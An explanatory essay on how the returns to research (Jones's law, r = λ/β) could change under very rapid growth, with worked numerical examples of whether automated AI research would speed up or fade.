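# Returns to research under very rapid growth: whether they stay stable, and whether growth has increasing or decreasing returns

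## What the returns to research are, and how they could change

The returns to research measure how much further a technology advances when more research goes into it. Economists use them to explain why economies grow at the rate they do. They have also become central to forecasts about artificial intelligence, because an AI system able to do AI research would be a technology that supplies its own researchers. Whether progress then speeds up or fades depends largely on r, the number of times the technology level doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research done on the technology so far) doubles.

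Most estimates of r come from periods in which research and technology both grew at fairly steady rates. The forecasts apply those estimates to a period in which both might grow many times faster. Nobody has observed such a period in AI, so the forecasts need either an argument that r would stay the same or an account of which way it would move.

### Jones's law

The equation comes from the economist Charles Jones, and researchers now apply it to chips, crops and software as well as to whole economies:

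dA/dt = θ A^(1−β) R^λ

A is the technology level, which measures how good the technology is. For computer hardware, it might be computations per dollar. For AI software, it might be the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so that A doubles when the same result takes half the compute. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the rate of discovery, or how much A rises per unit of time. R is research effort, which combines human researchers, AI researchers and compute for experiments into one quantity. θ is a constant that sets the units.

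The exponent λ (lambda) is the percentage by which the rate of discovery rises when research effort at a given moment rises by one percent. With λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make discoveries only about 1.5 times as fast, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. Economists call this duplication "stepping on toes".

β (beta) is easier to read after dividing both sides by A, which turns the rate of discovery into a growth rate:

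growth rate of A = θ A^(−β) R^λ

A positive β means that the same research effort produces a smaller proportional improvement as the technology gets better. This is often compared to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. With β = 0.5, once a technology has doubled, the same effort produces a growth rate only 71% as high as before.

Paul Romer's 1990 model left this drag out. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods for measuring these parameters, points out that Romer's model is the case β = 0 and λ = 1. In that case, a constant number of researchers produces a constant growth rate, and doubling their number permanently doubles that rate. *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) argued that time series from industrialised economies contradict such "scale effects". In Jones's amended model, a fixed number of researchers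 cannot sustain steady growth, and the long-run growth rate depends on quantities set outside the model, such as population growth.

The returns to research are the ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β. If research effort R has grown exponentially for a long time, the equation implies that A^β rises in proportion to R^λ, so A rises in proportion to R^(λ/β). Cumulative effort then grows at the same rate as current effort, and each time it doubles, A doubles r times. Therefore, r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. This holds on a balanced growth path, where inputs and technology each grow at a constant rate, and that restriction will matter below.

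### When the technology supplies the researchers

Suppose now that AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. If A measures how efficiently the software uses computing power, a doubling of A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares this to population growth in Jones's model: efficiency gains enlarge the population of automated researchers, and without them that population is fixed. Putting R in proportion to A gives

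growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

The sign of λ − β determines how the growth rate changes as A rises. The growth rate rises if λ is larger than β (so that r exceeds one), stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller.

A modest difference in β can determine whether successive doublings of A get faster or slower. Consider two cases in which λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes 4 months, but β is 0.5 in one (r = 1.2) and 0.75 in the other (r = 0.8). Each doubling makes the research problem harder, which multiplies the time needed for the next doubling by 2^β, but it also doubles research effort, which divides that time by 2^λ, or 1.52. With β = 0.5, 2^β is 1.41, so each doubling takes 0.933 times as long as the last. With β = 0.75, 2^β is 1.68, so each doubling takes 1.11 times as long as the last.

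| | r = 1.2 (β = 0.5) | r = 0.8 (β = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 4.0 months | 4.0 months |
| 2nd doubling | 3.7 months | 4.4 months |
| 5th doubling | 3.0 months | 6.1 months |
| 10th doubling | 2.1 months | 10.2 months |
| First ten doublings together | 30 months | 67 months |
| First twenty doublings together | 45 months | 256 months |

The two cases look similar over the early doublings, and an observer with slightly noisy data could easily mistake one for the other after a year. The twentieth doubling arrives in less than four years in one case and more than twenty in the other.

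In the r = 1.2 case, the doubling times form a shrinking geometric series that sums to about 60 months. Taken literally, this means the technology level A becomes infinite in five years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this; the usual view is that the equation stops describing reality somewhere before that date, though it may still fit well over a large range of A. He also traces the infinity to the assumption that improvements feed back without delay. If finding an improvement, building the next system and putting it to work always takes some minimum time, however short, then A can grow faster than any exponential but cannot reach infinity by a finite date. The 60-month figure is therefore best read as a property of the equation, although the shortening of the doubling times might describe real growth.

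In the r = 0.8 case (the right-hand column), progress slows even though machines design better machines throughout. This conflicts with the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

The value of r determines whether doublings get faster or slower, but the pace depends on the difference λ − β, so two people who agree on r can still disagree by a factor of two about dates. For example, if λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, r is again 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.966 times as long as the last, and the doubling times add up to about 117 months.

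### What "increasing returns" refers to

"Increasing returns" has at least three meanings in this literature, and an argument that returns increase in one sense often doesn't show that they increase in the others.

The oldest claim about returns concerns the production of goods with existing knowledge. Romer, in *Endogenous Technological Change*, built his model on the fact that ideas are nonrival, meaning any number of factories can use the same design at once. Doubling the factories and workers doubles output without any new ideas, so doubling the ideas too must more than double output, which is increasing returns to scale. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, a review of models built on ideas, describes a tight link between nonrivalry and increasing returns. The claim does not address how hard it is to find new knowledge.

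A separate meaning concerns how past discoveries affect the rate of new ones. If β is below one, the exponent 1 − β is positive, so a higher technology level raises the rate of discovery dA/dt even when research effort stays fixed. Past ideas provide better instruments, theory and code to build on. But if the exponent is also below one, fixed effort cannot sustain exponential growth. With β = 0.5, quadrupling A doubles the rate of discovery, but because A is four times as large, its growth rate halves.

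Increasing returns can also mean that the whole feedback loop, including the extra researchers that better technology supplies, is strong enough to raise the growth rate. This is the meaning relevant to forecasts of AI. The r = 0.8 example shows how much the meanings differ. Its β is 0.75, so past ideas help new ones, and goods production can have increasing returns to scale, but the growth rate still falls.

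Research gets harder whenever β is positive, but r can still be above one. Concluding that r must be below one because ideas are getting harder to find is the reverse confusion, and it is at least as common. With r = 1.2, keeping A growing at a constant rate takes 78% more research effort after each doubling of A. That is a severe decline in what a given team can achieve, but if the doubling also brings 100% more research effort, the increase is more than enough. With r = 0.8, it takes 138% more effort, so a 100% increase is too little. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues in this way that although research effort has had to grow to sustain progress in AI software, the software has probably improved faster than the effort has grown. The logic is sound, but how well the data support the argument has to be judged from the sector estimates.

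### The total-elasticity test

Jones's law with fully automated research is one special case. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general test. It uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one percent change in another. To apply the test, one traces every route by which the technology level affects the rate of discovery, multiplies the elasticities along each route, and adds the results. The sum, called the total elasticity, is the percentage by which the rate of discovery rises when the technology level rises by one percent.

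If the total elasticity exceeds one, returns are increasing: the rate of discovery rises proportionally more than the technology level, so the growth rate rises without added outside inputs. If the elasticity is below one, returns are decreasing, and the growth rate falls unless outside inputs keep growing. If it is exactly one, growth is exponential.

In the automated case there are two routes. A affects discovery directly with elasticity 1 − β, and it affects discovery through research effort with elasticity λ. The total is 1 − β + λ, or 1.1 and 0.85 in the two worked examples. It exceeds one exactly when r does. (Ord writes r for this total, so his r and the usual λ/β agree about the threshold and about nothing else.)

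Technology can still grow quickly under decreasing returns. Suppose r is 0.8 and the stock of chips grows by 30% a year, with all rates continuously compounded. If human researchers did the work and their effort also grew by 30% a year, the technology level A would eventually grow by 0.8 times 30%, or 24% a year. If AI systems running on the chips do the work, each gain in A adds to the gain in chips, and the long-run growth rate of A is r/(1 − r) times that of the chips, which is four times 30%, or 120% a year. A feedback loop just below the threshold therefore greatly amplifies growth in the inputs people supply from outside, but it can't sustain growth in A once those inputs stop growing.

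The test also shows why the threshold is not always r = 1. If a one percent rise in A raises research effort by only half a percent, the contribution through research is halved, and r = 1.2 gives a total elasticity of 0.8. Other routes can lower the threshold. Erdil and colleagues analyze a simple economy in which output pays for capital and capital drives research. Growth there is explosive when r plus α exceeds one, where α is the percentage by which output rises with one percent more capital. If α is a third, an r just above two thirds is enough. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the reasoning to several research sectors linked to one another and to the economy that finances them.

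The value of r depends on how we measure technology. If we measure it by the square of A instead of A, r doubles, because each doubling of A is two doublings of its square. The response of research effort to measured technology halves, so the product of r and this response is unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues note the same invariance for their measure of AI capability. An estimate of r therefore means little unless we know how research effort responds to the measure of technology used in that estimate.

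The test concerns the growth rate at the present technology level, and its result carries over to a later level only if the elasticities stay the same. In the r = 1.2 example, the doubling time falls from 4 months to 2 over the first ten doublings. If β then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the doubling time starts to lengthen, and about seven doublings later it is back at 4 months and still rising. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, meaning an acceleration that sustains itself for a time and then stops because the elasticities have changed. They think spurts are likely in AI, because automated research will probably help with some parts of model building more than others. A temporary spurt can still be large, since seventeen doublings would multiply the technology level by more than 100,000.

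### Three kinds of instability

A claim that the returns to research have changed, or will change, can refer to three different situations that can look identical in the data.

The true law may not be a power function. Jones's law gives A and R constant exponents, which is convenient but not required by theory. Ord offers the alternative dA/dt = A log A, which could arise if each of A researchers contributes in proportion to the logarithm of their total number, through weak spillovers from one another's work. Its total elasticity is 1 + 1/log A (with natural logarithms), which always exceeds one and always declines. An analyst who fits a power function where A is about 22,000 will find an exponent of 1.10, and one who fits it where A is about 485 million will find 1.05. Both fits will look good, and both analysts will predict an infinite technology level by some finite date. But growth under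 Ord's law is doubly exponential, which is very fast but keeps the technology level finite at every date. Ord concedes that this is a narrow class of functions and that any fishing-out or duplication could push growth out of it. Even without this example, a constant exponent is a local approximation, and there is evidence for it only over the range where it has held.

Returns can also change while the law stays constant, because the mix of inputs changes. Suppose λ stays at 0.6 and β at 0.5, and research effort is the sum of human and AI work, with either able to replace the other. A one percent rise in A then raises research effort by one percent multiplied by AI's share of that effort. The total elasticity is 0.5 when AI does none of the research and 0.8 when it does half, and it passes one when AI's share reaches five sixths. Growth then shifts from decreasing to increasing returns, although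 λ and β have not changed. The shift can go the other way if an input that AI cannot supply, such as compute for experiments, becomes scarce. This is the most tractable of the three kinds of instability, because a forecaster who knows how the inputs combine can calculate it in advance. Cunningham and colleagues think that the response of research effort to AI capability has been rising recently, though they have almost no direct evidence on its size.

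Finally, the measured number may not be r. The common shortcut divides the growth rate of A by the growth rate of R, which gives r only on a balanced growth path. Consider a technology with a true r of 1.2 whose research effort has long grown by 10% a year, so that A grows by 12%. Research effort now begins to grow by 100% a year (continuously compounded). On the first day A still grows by 12%, since the stock of researchers has not yet changed, and the ratio drops from 1.2 to 0.12. It reaches only about 0.48 after three years and about 0.83 after five. Someone relying on the ratio would conclude that the returns to research had collapsed and then begun to recover, although r never changed. The ratio is therefore misleading when research is speeding up, which is exactly when people want to use it. Cunningham and colleagues, who use the ratio in their calibration, say that they do not expect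 it to hold if AI feedback pushes growth off the balanced path, and they list measurement away from that path as future work.

The shortcut can also overestimate. For the chess program Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues found that it gave about three times the value they got by fitting the law to the full series. Research inputs are also hard to measure. In a young field, a narrow count of researchers starts from a low base and grows much faster than a broad one, so the choice of whom to count can determine whether the estimate is above or below one. In a passage that Erdil and colleagues quote, Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors explain that they left the falling price of light out of their study of research productivity because electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to it, and they did not know how to build a research series that would capture all the relevant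 work.

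## Why returns may change as a technology advances

The exponent β is the net result of two opposing effects that growth economists call "fishing out" (researchers use up the easy discoveries) and "standing on shoulders" (earlier discoveries supply tools for later ones). Economists can estimate only the difference between these effects from data on research and progress.

Suppose a 1% rise in the technology level A raises the rate of discovery by 0.9% through better tools and lowers it by 0.4% through exhausted ideas. The net effect is 0.5%, so β is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and with λ at 0.6 the returns to research r are 1.2. If the effect of better tools falls by a little more than a quarter, from 0.9% to 0.65%, β rises to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and r drops to 0.8. With fully automated research, growth speeds up in the first case and fades in the second.

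No theory requires the balance between these two effects to stay constant. How fast ideas run out depends on how many good ones remain, and how much old ideas help depends on whether they still apply to the remaining problems. Economists treat β as a constant largely because constant exponential growth requires power functions, as Jones (2022) remarks in *Recipes and Economic Growth*. A long record of steady growth is therefore some evidence that β was constant over the range the record covers, but the evidence is fairly weak because a slowly rising β also gives steady growth if research effort grows a little faster each decade.

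### Combining old ideas

One way to find out how the balance might shift is to model where new ideas come from. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) models new ideas as combinations of existing ones, much as an agricultural research station breeds new plant varieties by crossing existing ones. Growth could be explosive in such a model because the number of possible pairs rises much faster than the number of ideas. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs and two hundred make 19,900. If a fixed share of pairs yields something useful, doubling the stock of ideas roughly quadruples the rate of discovery. That is a total elasticity of about two without any added researchers, or a β of −1 in Jones's law.

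But someone has to test the pairs of ideas. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited more by our ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones than by our ability to generate them. Matt Clancy's essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* explains that early on, a society can usually investigate every possible new idea, so growth accelerates as the possibilities multiply. Later there are more possibilities than the society has resources to investigate, and R&D effort determines the pace of growth. From then on, as Jones puts it, the combinatorics plays essentially no formal role in the growth rate. So returns fall in this model even though the supply of untried ideas never runs out. Automated researchers might supply the scarce capacity to test them, at least for ideas that don't need slow or expensive experiments.

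Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) use a simpler combinatorial model to explain the Industrial Revolution. People make new goods by combining or modifying earlier ones, and this process has stayed the same for at least 200,000 years. It nevertheless produces a very long period of slow change and then, with probability one, a sudden takeoff. An economist who measured the returns to invention during the slow period would have found them low and stable, with little evidence that a takeoff was coming.

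This account doesn't explain the century after the takeoff well. Clancy points out that growth in output per person has been remarkably consistent for a hundred years, when a purely combinatorial process should have kept accelerating. Weitzman's testing limit is one way to resolve this. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl used another in their 2019 growth model based on combinations. Jones reports that they assumed the percentage gain in new ideas from one percent more combinations shrinks toward zero, which rules out explosive growth. This assumption makes the model fit modern growth, but the fit can't count as evidence that returns fade, because the model assumes they do.

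### How good the combinations are

Counting combinations doesn't measure how good they are. The economist George Akerlof reportedly raised this problem at an early seminar where Paul Romer presented such calculations, asking whether most of the combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream".

In Jones's model, a recipe includes or leaves out each of N ingredients, so there are 2^N possible recipes, about a thousand for ten ingredients and a million for twenty. Each recipe's productivity is drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and the economy uses only the best recipe found so far. After K draws, the chance that the next one is better than all the previous ones is about 1/K, whatever the distribution. The size of the improvement depends on the distribution's upper tail, meaning how quickly recipes become rarer as their productivity rises.

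If the productivity of recipes follows an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, each doubling of the number of recipes raises the best productivity by about the same fixed amount. One extra ingredient doubles the number of recipes, so the best productivity rises in proportion to the number of ingredients, N. If N grows by 2% a year, productivity eventually does too. Without combinations, an exponentially growing number of draws from the same distribution would give only linear progress. Samuel Kortum got steady growth from exponentially growing draws in a 1997 model, but he needed a Pareto distribution, in which outstanding ideas are far more common.

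Distributions with other tails lead to quite different futures. In each row of the table, N grows at a constant rate. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of quality follows a normal curve. The Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for lifespans, has an even thinner tail than the normal.

| Distribution of recipe quality | Best recipe rises with | Growth of productivity | Returns to research as N rises |
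|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | N | Steady, at the growth rate of N | Constant |
| Normal | √N | Steady, at half that rate | Constant |
| Lognormal | Roughly the exponential of √N | Accelerating | Rising |
| Gompertz | log N | Linear, so the growth rate fades | Falling |

The value of r also depends on how researchers add ingredients. Jones models this with a version of Jones's law that includes spillovers from past work and duplication among researchers. If λ is 0.6 and the exponent on past ingredients is 0.5, the number of ingredients grows 1.2 times as fast as research effort. This makes r 1.2 if quality is exponentially distributed and 0.6 if it is normally distributed. Researchers find ingredients equally easily in both cases, so whether r is above or below one depends only on the shape of the tail. With lognormal quality, the ratio of productivity growth to research growth doubles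 each time N quadruples.

Jones offers evidence for the combinatorial version. In Kortum's model, a constant flow of valuable ideas sustains steady growth, while the combinatorial version, with its thin tails, requires a rising flow because each success is small. Patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all risen substantially, which fits the combinatorial version. Jones also cites Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas, who found that novel combinations of older technologies accounted for half of US patents in the 1800s and over three quarters in recent decades. But patent counts also depend on law and business strategy, so they are weak evidence for choosing between the models.

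We can't infer the shape of the quality distribution's tail from steady past growth either. Jones calculates that growth would also be steady if recipe quality were lognormally distributed and the number of recipes people test grew faster than exponentially but slower than combinatorially. So two economies with the same growth history could respond very differently once automated research speeds up testing. In the model, each recipe's quality is also independent of the others', though recipes that share most of their ingredients presumably tend to be similar in quality.

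### Ceilings, and what comes after them

Jones's law puts no limit on how far a technology can improve. With a constant β, diminishing returns slow progress but never stop it, which Ord describes as a by-product of the power function. Real technologies have limits, however, and returns must fall as a technology approaches them.

Some limits are mathematical. If a kernel (the low-level code that carries out a model's arithmetic on a chip) already runs at 50% of the chip's capacity, it can run at most twice as fast on that chip. In Jones's recipe model, if the quality of recipes is uniformly distributed up to some maximum, each new ingredient roughly halves the gap between the best recipe and that maximum, so searching through combinations gets close to the maximum very quickly.

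Whether progress appears to hit a limit also depends on how it is measured. Ord gives the example of a system whose accuracy reaches 100%. Its progress levels off when measured by accuracy, but rises to infinity when measured by the average time between failures.

Other limits are physical or specific to one approach. Ord notes that the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, that the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best algorithm for the same compute, and that training data may lack information that some skills need. An intelligence explosion could therefore stop well below the limits of intelligence itself.

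The height of a ceiling can also depend on another input. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic progress and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 multiplies capability by ten, but raising it further has no effect. They offer the formula because work by Gundlach and colleagues indicates that algorithmic progress has mostly helped large training runs. But they note that researchers may instead have developed algorithms for large runs because compute was growing. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs.

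A technology can keep improving after one approach to it reaches its limit. Lighting moved from one kind of lamp to another, and each new kind gave researchers more room for improvement. Returns measured within a single approach fall toward zero as it nears its limit, then jump when a new approach replaces it. A data series that spans several approaches averages over these swings, and the r estimated from it applies to the future only if new approaches keep arriving at a similar rate relative to progress.

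Rapid growth uses up each approach in fewer years, so successors are needed sooner. Cunningham and colleagues think AI agents may be good at the algorithmic progress that benchmarks capture but less good at major breakthroughs. The economist Songyuan Teng asks whether, in human research, recombining existing ideas crowds out fundamentally new ones.

### A growth spurt worked through

An acceleration can also end with no ceiling on the part of the technology that AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues show this with two processes, both necessary for building a model, whose compute costs add. Efficiency is the inverse of cost, so overall efficiency A satisfies

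1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

AI improves A2, the efficiency of one process, while A1, the efficiency of the other, stays fixed. The AI-improved process uses a share s = A1/(A1 + A2) of total compute. A one percent improvement in A2 raises overall efficiency, A, by s percent. When A2 is a tenth of A1, the AI-improved process uses ten of every eleven units of compute, so s is about 0.91. As A2 rises, s shrinks, and each further one percent improvement raises A by less.

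Suppose, purely for illustration, that a one percent rise in A2 directly raises the rate of discovery by 0.5%, and that a one percent rise in A raises it by another 0.8% by making the AI more capable. The improvement in A2 reaches the capability loop only through A, so the loop contributes 0.8s. There is one more term. The growth rate of A equals s times the growth rate of A2, and a one percent rise in A2 lowers s by (1 − s) percent. The total elasticity for overall efficiency is therefore

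0.5 + 0.8s − (1 − s) = 1.8s − 0.5

It exceeds one only while s is above five sixths, which means while A2 is less than a fifth of A1.

| A2 as a multiple of A1 | Cost share s | Total elasticity | Growth rate of A, relative to its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 1.28 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 1.14 | 95% |
| 0.2 | 83% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 63% | 0.63 | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.40 | 65% |
| 10 | 9% | −0.34 | 6% |

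The size of the spurt depends on the starting point. If A2 starts at a hundredth of A1, overall efficiency rises about 17-fold before its growth rate peaks. If A2 starts at a tenth of A1, overall efficiency less than doubles before the peak, and its growth rate increases by only about 5%. Either way, A can never exceed A1 unless something improves the other process.

Overall growth peaks when A2 is 0.2 of A1, but the growth rate of A2 keeps rising until A2 reaches 0.6 of A1. A laboratory that tracked only the work done by its AI systems would therefore see acceleration for some time after overall progress had begun to slow.

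Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to bring larger gains in processes where checking a result takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, than in those where it takes many, such as designing new architectures. They reason from first principles and call for data on which algorithms AI is improving most.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

The link between algorithms and what AI systems can do with them can weaken in a similar way. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which affect economic output. Only the narrow ones are part of the feedback loop, so progress in algorithms can accelerate even without gains in broad capabilities.

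Broad capabilities accelerate only if algorithmic progress continues to improve them enough. The elasticity of broad capabilities with respect to A is the percentage by which they rise when A rises by one percent, and the "superelasticity" is the percentage by which that elasticity changes for the same rise in A. For broad capabilities to accelerate, the total elasticity of the algorithmic loop plus the superelasticity must exceed one.

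Suppose the loop's total elasticity is 1.1 and the superelasticity is −0.2. When the level of algorithms, A, doubles, its growth rate rises by about 7%. But each percentage gain in A then improves broad capabilities by about 13% less, so broad capabilities grow about 7% more slowly than before the doubling.

The superelasticity could plausibly be negative. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, but progress on other practical tasks may need data that better algorithms don't supply. Ord makes a similar point about reinforcement learning, which has driven much recent progress by training models on problems whose answers a program can check. Where no such check exists, performance might plateau even with unlimited compute.

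The available evidence leans the other way, though it doesn't quite address this case. Cunningham and colleagues guess that the superelasticity for capabilities in general is close to zero, because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (a score that combines many benchmarks) have risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. That inference holds only if better algorithms act like extra compute at every scale, and Gundlach's results cast doubt on this. A benchmark index may also miss the messier abilities that would lag behind.

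The boundary between narrow and broad progress is less clear than it is in the model. Mathematics and much of programming are also easy to check, so narrow progress could still matter a good deal to the economy. Cunningham and colleagues add that a system pursuing benchmark gains might discover algorithms that learn from far fewer examples and continue learning during use. Narrow progress could then become broad quite quickly.

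### How long an acceleration can last

Ord considers how long an acceleration lasts by looking at its "generation time", the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. This time depends on what is being improved. Designing a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest features on chips, takes decades. Better pretraining takes months, and an improvement to the scaffold (the software around a model that manages its work) can take seconds. The very short loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of gains quickly if the rest stays the same.

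A made-up example shows how a minimum generation time affects growth. Each loop raises the level of technology, A, by 20%. The first loop takes 26 weeks, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of two weeks. A grows at about 44% a year at first. Growth accelerates for 25 loops, or roughly four and a half years, by which time A has risen about 95-fold. After that, every loop takes two weeks, and A grows at a constant rate of more than a hundredfold a year. If the loops had kept getting 10% shorter, infinitely many would have fitted into five years.

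Ord finds roughly the following path quite plausible. Human research first drives exponential growth. Automation then shortens the loop and growth accelerates, until the generation time nears its minimum and growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate. Eventually A levels off near a ceiling. There would be increasing returns only in the middle stage, while the loop was getting shorter.

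Ord's analysis also limits what anyone can conclude from measurements made during the growth. Suppose a measure of AI capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Someone using the standard power function would infer that the measure will reach infinity at a finite date. But if the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure never reaches infinity, and its total elasticity falls toward one. Ord counts an elasticity above one as only limited evidence for an explosion, because returns at levels nobody has reached could still change the outcome. He recommends also tracking how the elasticity changes and how far the generation time can fall.

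Models with constant returns can still be useful. Ord responds to the objection about ceilings by arguing that the ceilings may be many orders of magnitude away, in which case a model that ignores them could still apply across a huge range of capability.

His own formula for a ceiling, which subtracts a small term that grows faster than progress, allows a rough calculation. If the total elasticity starts at 1.1, it is still 1.09 when A reaches one percent of the ceiling, and it falls below one at about a tenth of the ceiling. Growth therefore accelerates for nearly 17 doublings of A if the ceiling is a million times the starting level, but for only between three and four if it is a hundred times that level. The reply depends on how far AI software is below its ceiling.

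Returns to research may change even while a technology is far from its ceiling. In the growth spurt, A2 had no ceiling, but the acceleration ended when A2 reached a fifth of A1. The forces that make up β could also change at any level of technology.

Researchers who have studied these mechanisms reach somewhat different conclusions. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, in a note for METR, a research organisation that assesses risks from frontier AI, write that they don't find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming and can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Ord told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that AI systems improving their successors probably won't ignite an intelligence explosion, with some emphasis on "probably". This doesn't reassure him much, because even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of human-paced progress into each year.

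## Why returns may change when research grows quickly and unevenly

Returns can also change because of how fast research grows, even if the technology has become no harder to improve. A field that expands by a few percent a year can add trained people and equipment in roughly fixed proportions. But AI labour could multiply many times within a year while the stock of chips, the number of human experts and the length of a clinical trial stay about the same. With so little growth in the other inputs, each further percentage increase in AI labour might add less than it used to.

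### Substitution between research inputs

Economists usually describe this with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula. If L is AI labour and K is experimental compute (the computing power that tests research ideas), research effort is

R = [a L^ρ + (1 − a) K^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight a lies between zero and one. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. When σ is below one, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, and R approaches a ceiling that depends only on K.

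A one percent rise in AI labour raises research effort by s percent, where

s = a L^ρ / [a L^ρ + (1 − a) K^ρ]

This is AI labour's share of the sum in the brackets and, if the laboratory divides its budget efficiently, its share of research spending. The ratio s/(1 − s) is proportional to (L/K)^ρ, so the share stays constant as L/K changes only when σ is exactly one. If σ is 0.5, for instance, ρ is −1, and doubling AI labour relative to compute halves the ratio.

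When better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, the total elasticity is 1 − β + λs, which exceeds one when s is greater than 1/r.

Suppose r is 1.5 (λ = 0.6, β = 0.4), AI labour's share starts at 0.8, and experimental compute is fixed. Acceleration stops when AI labour's share falls to the threshold of two thirds. At that point the ratio of AI labour's share to compute's share has fallen from 4:1 to 2:1, so L^ρ has to halve. If σ = 0.5, this happens when AI labour has doubled. If σ = 5/6 (about 0.83, so ρ = −0.2), AI labour has to double five times, a 32-fold rise.

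| σ | Growth in AI labour when acceleration stops | Peak growth rate of A, relative to the start | Growth in AI labour when the growth rate is back where it began | Ceiling on research effort, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 1.03 | 3.8-fold | 5 |
| 0.67 | 4-fold | 1.06 | 14-fold | 25 |
| 0.83 | 32-fold | 1.16 | 800-fold | 3,125 |
| 0.91 | 1,024-fold | 1.34 | 640,000-fold | 9.8 million |

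A small difference in σ matters a great deal, because AI labour grows by a factor of 2^(1/|ρ|) before the acceleration ends. But even for high values of σ, the growth rate rises little before it peaks, as the third column shows. At σ = 0.83 it rises by only 16%, whereas it would have doubled over the same range if the share had stayed at one.

The falling share removes most of the potential acceleration well before it stops the acceleration entirely. Research effort peaks at about 13 times its starting level, far below the ceiling of 3,125, so a high ceiling doesn't imply a long or strong acceleration.

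The scarce input could also be something other than experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues list human labour, compute for running the AI researchers, compute for training and high-quality data. Some of these limit research and others limit the gains a model gets from better algorithms, but both kinds weaken the feedback loop in much the same way.

### How automation moves the share

The example kept the division of tasks between AI and everything else fixed. Automation changes that division, and it pushes AI's share up.

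Suppose research consists of many equally important tasks with an elasticity of substitution of σ between them. AI does a fraction f of the tasks and people do the rest, and each group spreads its labour evenly over its own tasks. If L is AI labour and H is human labour, the ratio of AI's share to the human share is

(f/(1 − f))^(1/σ) × (L/H)^(−(1 − σ)/σ)

The first factor rises as AI takes over more tasks, and the second falls as AI labour outgrows human labour. The table uses σ = 0.5 and the same λ and β as before, so returns are increasing when AI's share is above two thirds.

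| Tasks automated | AI labour, relative to human labour | AI's share | Total elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 20% | 0.72 |
| 75% | 4 | 69% | 1.02 |
| 75% | 8 | 53% | 0.92 |
| 90% | 16 | 84% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 64 | 56% | 0.94 |

Automating another quarter of the tasks moves the system from decreasing to increasing returns, but doubling AI labour then brings back decreasing returns. The two effects cancel when the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks rises by 1 − σ percent for each one percent rise in AI labour relative to human labour. If AI labour grows a hundredfold and σ is 0.5, that ratio has to rise tenfold, for example from 80% of tasks automated to nearly 98%. If σ is 0.83, going from 80% to 90% is enough.

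These figures understate the feedback while automation is under way, because they leave out the direct gain from automating a task. Moving from the first row of the table to the second raises research effort by about 54% with no extra labour of either kind. If better AI makes the extra tasks automatable, then A also raises the rate of discovery in this way, and the total elasticity should include that effect.

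As long as some research tasks remain unautomated, research effort can't exceed human labour multiplied by (1 − f)^(−1/(1 − σ)), however much AI labour there is. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also derives this limit. With σ = 0.5 and 90% of tasks automated (f = 0.9), the limit is 100 times what the human researchers could do alone. At 99% it is 10,000 times. If AI takes over a tenth of the remaining tasks each year, the limit rises by about 23% a year. With r at 1.5, long-run growth in the technology level is then rapid but steady, at no more than about 37% a year.

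Matt Clancy's essay *What if we could automate invention?* explains a 2017 finding by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones that automating invention leads to rapidly accelerating growth only if the automation is complete. If it is incomplete and the remaining parts are important enough, growth is steady. Over a long enough period, going from automating 99% of tasks to 100% can therefore matter more than going from 50% to 99%. Over a short period it may not, since a ceiling of 10,000 times human effort leaves room for a great deal of acceleration.

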